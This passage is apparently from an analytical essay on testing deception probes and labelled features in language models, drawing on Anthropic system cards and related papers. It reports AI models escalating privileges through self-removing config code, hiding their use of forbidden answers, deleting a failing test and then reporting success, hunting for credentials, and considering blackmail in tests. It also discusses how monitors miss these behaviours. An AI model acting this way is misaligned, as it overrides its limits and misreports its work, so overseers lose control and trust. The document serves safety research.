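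The probe catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest responses, which is 9,999. Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are right, or 0.94%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of responses is deceptive, the recall is $r$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies this to the same probe in different settings.

| Deceptive responses | Alarms that are right |
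|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% |

Many test sets resemble the first row because researchers collect similar numbers of lies and honest replies. AUROC doesn't change with the base rate, so it doesn't reflect the difference.

The probe can still be useful. A flagged response is about 94 times more likely to be deceptive than one picked at random, and reviewing 10,094 responses is far easier than reviewing a million. A second detector with the same error rates could check the flagged responses, and if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 47% of the responses flagged by both would be deceptive. Such independence is unlikely, though, because two probes trained on similar data will probably both flag the same detective stories.

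A single alarm is therefore not enough evidence to accuse a model or shut it down. For half the alarms to be right at this base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. To show with 95% confidence that a probe achieves this, a researcher would need more than 31,000 independent honest responses with no false alarms, because seeing none in $n$ responses shows only that the rate is below about $3/n$. She would need many more if the responses came from a few scenarios, since they would not be independent.

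The honest responses also have to resemble the ones the probe will be used on. If 5% of a chatbot's replies are fiction and the probe flags half of those, the false-alarm rate is at least 2.5%, even if the researcher measured a lower rate on ordinary questions.

### A protocol for testing a deception label

A team that wants others to rely on a deception label could proceed as follows.

1. Define the target before collecting data. Decide whether the label is supposed to detect known falsehoods, lies or strategic deception, and write down how people will classify doubtful cases such as role-play.

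2. Split the data by scenario into three parts. Use the first to find and name the direction, the second to choose the layer and the threshold, and the third for one final test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divides 1,200 texts in this way, with 60% for training its autoencoders, 20% for scoring features and 20% for testing what they do. Its researchers kept the 150 highest-ranked features from each autoencoder, and they decline to report as a finding that all of these passed the threshold, since the ranking guaranteed it.

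3. Reserve at least one whole kind of deception for the final test. If the first two parts contain fabrications and exaggerations, the third should also contain omissions.

4. Record the label, layer, threshold and baselines before the final test, along with the margin by which the label has to win. Also record what result would make the team give the label up. *Case Study*, an online assessment of sparse autoencoder features, observes that most papers never do this. It adds that showing a feature's top passages is circular as a test, because the label came from those passages.

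5. Include plenty of honest text about deception, such as summaries of fraud trials, crime fiction, sarcasm and truthful denials. *Case Study* describes such tests as rare. A label that fails here may still be a good label for the topic of deception.

6. Run every baseline on the same final test: word counts, random directions, shuffled labels, an untrained network and a direct question to the model. Calculate the margins of error by resampling whole scenarios, not single responses.

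7. Report the lies that the detector missed and the honest replies that it flagged, at the threshold fixed earlier and separately for each kind of deception. An overall score can hide a complete failure. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors had overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on lies that no instruction had asked for. Then work out what share of alarms would be right at a realistic base rate.

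8. Test whether the direction affects deception by steering or ablating it on prompts that played no part in finding it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) fits its direction and ranks features on half of 1,600 statements and measures the effects of ablation on the other half. Compare the results with random directions of the same size, or with unrelated features that are about equally active. Predict beforehand how the model's answers should change, and read the answers to see whether they became more honest or merely worse.

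## Labelled internal states in safety assessments

Developers already use deception labels that haven't been through tests like these. When Anthropic assesses a new model, its researchers look for labelled features in the model's hidden states and describe what they find in a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes this work in detail. The company gave this model only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at hacking.

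### Searching transcripts for "strategic manipulation"

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They listed concepts to look for, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend). An automated pipeline wrote contrasting pairs of texts, which the researchers used to pick out a feature for each concept. They added features that had stood out when they investigated individual transcripts.

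They then searched transcripts from the model's training in four steps:

1. They recorded the highest activation that each feature reached anywhere in a transcript.
2. They flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1% compared with a calibration set.
3. A pipeline based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction.
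4. They filtered the remaining groups for worrying behaviour and read the most worrying ones themselves.

A flag means little on its own. If the list had 100 features, each with an independent 1% chance of flagging an ordinary transcript, 63% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Longer transcripts also get more flags, because the highest value tends to rise with the number of values. In a transcript equivalent to ten calibration transcripts joined together, each feature would have a 9.6% chance of raising a flag.

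The later steps are meant to remove such false alarms, but Anthropic doesn't report how many features were on the list or how many flagged transcripts turned out to be harmless. Readers therefore can't work out how often a transcript flagged for "strategic manipulation" contained real misconduct. The published episodes can't be used to estimate that rate, because the researchers chose them for their worrying behaviour.

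In one of these episodes, the "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model couldn't complete a task in a web browser with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands directly. Features labelled "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active at the time. The model's behavior in both episodes would interest a safety team even if the features had different labels.

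The concern about a third episode depends much more on the label. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this workaround. The researchers accept that the solution was valid, but worry that training on it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally binding. Without the label, there would be little reason to worry, since many programmers would have done the same.

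The search led the researchers to fix some problems in training. They never rewarded or penalised the model for its feature activations, which avoids teaching it to misbehave in ways that the features miss.

### An exploit that removed itself

In rare cases, earlier versions of the model did something wrong and then covered it up. Anthropic hasn't seen this in the final version. In one case, the model lacked permission to edit files it needed to change. It found a way to put code into a configuration file that would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and wrote the code to remove itself after running. In a comment in the code, the model wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean.

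The transcript alone shows that the model got around its permissions, called its method "sneaky" and removed the traces, but not why it removed them. Programmers often clean up temporary changes, and the researchers accept that the reason given in the comment is technically plausible.

The labels imply a motive for the model's actions. Features related to strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the cleanup commands, and a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active on the line that set off the exploit. The verbalizer of a natural language autoencoder described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection".

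But the "concealed actions" feature could be active because of the kind of code involved, whatever the model was trying to do. Code that gains forbidden privileges and then deletes itself looks like malware, and features for malware and backdoors had been active since the model planned the exploit.

Three experiments could have counted against the label:

- **An innocent task with the same code.** A user asks for a temporary configuration change that removes itself. If the manipulation features are just as active, they don't indicate a motive.
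- **A log that the model can't change.** The prompt says that the system permanently records every edit. If the model adds the cleanup just as often, it probably isn't trying to hide anything.
- **Suppressing the features.** If they represent a plan to avoid detection, the model should still write the exploit but add the cleanup less often. Suppressing equally active features with unrelated labels should have a smaller effect.

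Anthropic reports none of these tests for this episode, so concealment remains a reasonable suspicion.

In another cover-up, the labels add little to what the model wrote. The researchers had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it without saying where it came from. It also deliberately widened its margin of error, reasoning that the result should look "tight but not implausibly tight". This reasoning is strong evidence that it wanted to avoid suspicion, even without the "avoiding suspicion" feature that was active at the same time.

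No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, and the researchers took this as a sign that the search itself was an accident. This is weak evidence, because features with deception labels can stay inactive when a model lies, as they did in the Secret Hitler game.

When the model then wrote that its actions had been unintentional, features labelled "theft rationalization" and "just following orders" were active. The researchers thought this suggested the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat dishonest excuse. But by their own account the search was an accident, so the explanation was true of the search at least. A feature that responds to excuses would be active for true ones as well as false ones. The model may have been excusing its deliberate use of the answer, but the labels don't show whether it was.

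### Effects that the labels didn't predict

Anthropic tested some labels by steering. In one episode, the model lacked the credentials it needed to sign a code change. When the user replied that the model had managed this before, the model searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested using low-level tools to read that memory.

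Strongly amplifying this feature made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse to continue, although the label alone might suggest that amplification would make it take more risks. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search for credentials, but it did so because the model no longer considered searching and tried to do the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made bad behaviour more common, and stronger amplification then made it rarer.

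The researchers suggest that such features represent both a forbidden action and the fact that it is bad, so a small amount of the feature makes the model represent the action, while a large amount makes it refuse. The ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature support this, as all were for negative, agitated emotions, such as "enraged". If the researchers are right, a monitor based on this feature will raise alarms both when a model does something dangerous and when it represents the action as dangerous and stops.

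The researchers took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had it continue from just before that point. Surprisingly, adding emotion directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while adding directions for frustration and paranoia made them rarer. The negative directions also made the model deliberate more before it acted. In sessions without added directions, positive emotion directions scored higher before destructive actions than before harmless ones, which fits these results.

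These effects would be the same whatever anyone called the directions, but the researchers' explanation, that unhappy people tend to ruminate and feel less able to act, depends on the names.

### Does the model recognise a test?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than it would in real use. To look for recognition that didn't appear in the model's output, Anthropic applied the verbalizer to the hidden state at the colon just before each reply. Another language model then judged whether the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a test.

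The researchers first removed scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. Of the replies to the remaining scenarios, 83.0% showed no sign of test awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed some, which mostly appeared only in the verbalizer's descriptions. Among about 2,700 replies from real coding work inside the company, the method found test awareness not mentioned in the reply in only seven (about 0.3%).

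This large difference shows that the method responds to something more common in tests, which might be drama. In one test, a user asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium on an illegal marketplace, which seldom happens in office coding. The researchers acknowledge that false alarms could be more common in real conversations where more is at stake. A better control would use such conversations, for example ones with real users in distress.

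The researchers also built a probe from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without calling it a test. The probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. The card presents four examples that both methods flagged, with probe scores in the top 5%, and the researchers say the agreement made them more confident. But even if the methods were unrelated, about 5% of the replies that the verbalizer flagged would score that high on the probe by chance, or about 50 in every 1,000.

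In another case, the methods gave conflicting results. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader. They were inclined to trust the verbalizer and suggested the autoencoder might be too small to have learned one.

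That is plausible, since even large dictionaries lack features for many concepts. The task's instructions also mentioned a reward, so it would not be surprising if the model represented a grader. But if agreement between methods counts as support for the finding, disagreement should count against it, since otherwise a second method could only confirm the first.

The best evidence that test awareness affects behavior came from an experiment in which the researchers weakened three directions related to tests and monitoring in an early version of the model. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more, mainly by helping users with harmful requests. Control directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller effects or none that were statistically significant. Deception barely increased, and no transcript scored above 4 out of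 10 for it.

#### Later system cards

By November 2026, Anthropic had changed how it measured test awareness. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect test awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

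These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6% from April, which counted replies instead of whole transcripts and didn't require a connection to any choice. Requiring a connection is an improvement, since a model may notice that a scenario looks artificial and still behave as it would have anyway. But the connection is only the judge's interpretation of the readouts. To show that awareness changed the choice, someone would have to remove the awareness and see whether the model chose differently.

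cheema criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, the 43% is hard to use. If the model behaved better in those transcripts because it thought it was being watched, the audit overstates how safe it is. If it behaved worse because it thought nothing was real, the audit understates it. So Anthropic kept using labelled internal states and applied them more widely, but the later card did much less to establish what they imply about the model's safety.

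### Words from the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) used the Jacobian lens for similar audits. In a test where a model could blackmail someone, the lens returned words such as "leverage" and "panic", even when nothing like them was explicit in the model's output. It also returned "fake" and "fictional", which the researchers interpreted as the model recognising a test. When they ablated the directions for such words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it hadn't before.

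The label "leverage" is weaker evidence of a plan to blackmail than it sounds. A scenario designed to make blackmail possible has to give the model leverage, and a model that understood the scenario could represent that leverage while deciding not to use it.

The researchers also audited two models that had been trained to misbehave, which let them compare the readouts with the known training. One had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Its readouts included "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its readouts included "secretly" and "trick".

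Anthropic asked an outside interpretability researcher to write a public review of the paper. The reviewer's verdict varied from case to case:

| Case | Verdict | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail test | Fairly persuasive that the unexpected words appear, with no good alternative explanation | The effect of ablation may come partly from changes in what the model writes |
| Search results containing a prompt injection (text meant to hijack the model) | Very impressive, because the reviewer wouldn't have thought of this explanation | Someone needs to automate the search through all the readouts |
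| Monitoring for hidden deception | Circumstantial evidence that it could work | There would probably be many false positives |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | Not particularly impressive | It is probably easy to detect, because one prominent direction represents it |
| Exploiting reward models | Very impressive, because finding this behaviour had taken many researchers a while | Training on one odd behaviour may make a model represent it all the time, which real models might not do |

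#### What ablating "fake" shows

The reviewer objects to the ablation result because removing the direction for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word. Suppose a model writes that its situation looks fake in 60 of 100 runs and never blackmails anyone. After ablation, it writes this in 10 runs and commits blackmail in 8. The model may no longer recognise the test, or it may still recognise it but be unable to say so, which changes its later reasoning because each new token depends on the text so far. The reviewer suspects that deleting the words from the model's vocabulary could also greatly reduce how often it mentions being tested.

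The reviewer still expects some of the effect to be real, because the model originally never committed blackmail, even in the runs where it didn't mention a test (40 in the example). Not mentioning a test therefore wasn't enough to cause blackmail. This argument is good but not conclusive. The model may have stayed silent about a test in those runs because it had rejected blackmail immediately and had nothing to discuss. It might act differently in runs where it would have discussed the test but couldn't.

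Researchers could separate the two explanations by blocking the words in the output while leaving the hidden states alone, then comparing the resulting rate of blackmail with the rate after ablation. They could also give the model identical text up to the moment of decision and measure how ablation changes the probability of each action before the model writes anything more.

Another experiment in the same paper partly avoids this problem. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, which they hadn't trained it on. The lens now returned "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" in these conversations, and ablating the corresponding directions largely undid the improvement. Because nobody asked the model to reflect there, a change in what it said about ethics is a less likely explanation,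 though still possible.

### Leads and proof

There is a good case for using unvalidated labels, because a false lead wastes some of an investigator's time, while a true one may reveal something that the transcript doesn't. This happened with the prompt injection and with the faulty training examples that Anthropic found after a verbalizer's output mentioned Russian. The outside reviewer considers the Jacobian lens clearly useful for suggesting explanations but less useful for confirming them.

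On this view, several imperfect methods can also support one another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods. When the verbalizer mentions a concept consistently, especially at several tokens, Anthropic treats this as "solid evidence" that the model represents the concept.

A vivid label on a feature can influence how people read a transcript. An investigator who sees "strategic manipulation" above a file search may read the search as scheming. If the feature had only a number, she would have called the same search careless. Labels may have the same effect on the language models that sort and judge transcripts.

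A developer could measure how labels influence readers by giving the same transcripts to three groups. One group would see the real labels, another would see labels taken from unrelated features, and the third would see none. If the unrelated labels also made readers more likely to find deception, the developer would know how much of a typical finding comes from the wording.

Agreement between methods may also be weaker evidence than it seems. The Jacobian lens and the lists of promoted tokens that the system card uses to illustrate features both depend on the model's unembedding matrix, and the verbalizer is a modified copy of the model. The reviewer expects the lens and natural language autoencoders to make related errors because both rely on how the model represents its vocabulary, but thinks their agreement still provides some support. The methods also respond to the same transcript,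 so if the model has written "sneaky", several of them may simply be picking up that word.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts involve concealment. One method flags 60 of these and 90 of the other 900, so 40% of its 150 flags are right. The table shows what happens if a second method checks the flagged transcripts.

| Second method | Concealment confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Share of confirmed flags that are right |
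|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent errors | 36 of 60 | 9 of 90 | 80% |
| Tends to make the same errors | 48 of 60 | 45 of 90 | 52% |
| Always agrees with the first | 60 of 60 | 90 of 90 | 40% |

To find out which row applies, researchers would need to run both methods on transcripts known to be innocent and count how often both raise the same false alarm. Until someone does this, the best support for a label is evidence from outside the hidden states, such as a faulty training file or a change in behaviour that the label predicted.

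A label is a good reason to investigate a transcript, but it isn't enough on its own to establish the model's motives. A developer who publishes a label as an account of those motives should at least report how many transcripts each feature flagged and how many of those were harmless, and present the model's own words separately from the labels.

### Labels in production monitors

Anthropic's interpretability team now relies more than before on tools that translate hidden states into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. The company now runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

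One reason for the change is that what models write may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that several models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

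In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute similarly cautions that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. It also warns that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

These trends make labels more necessary and harder to check. In the database episode, investigators could compare the "avoiding suspicion" feature with the model's written statement that it wanted its answer to look plausible. If a future model did the same without writing such a statement, investigators would have only the label and a suspiciously accurate answer, and would need experiments to check the label.
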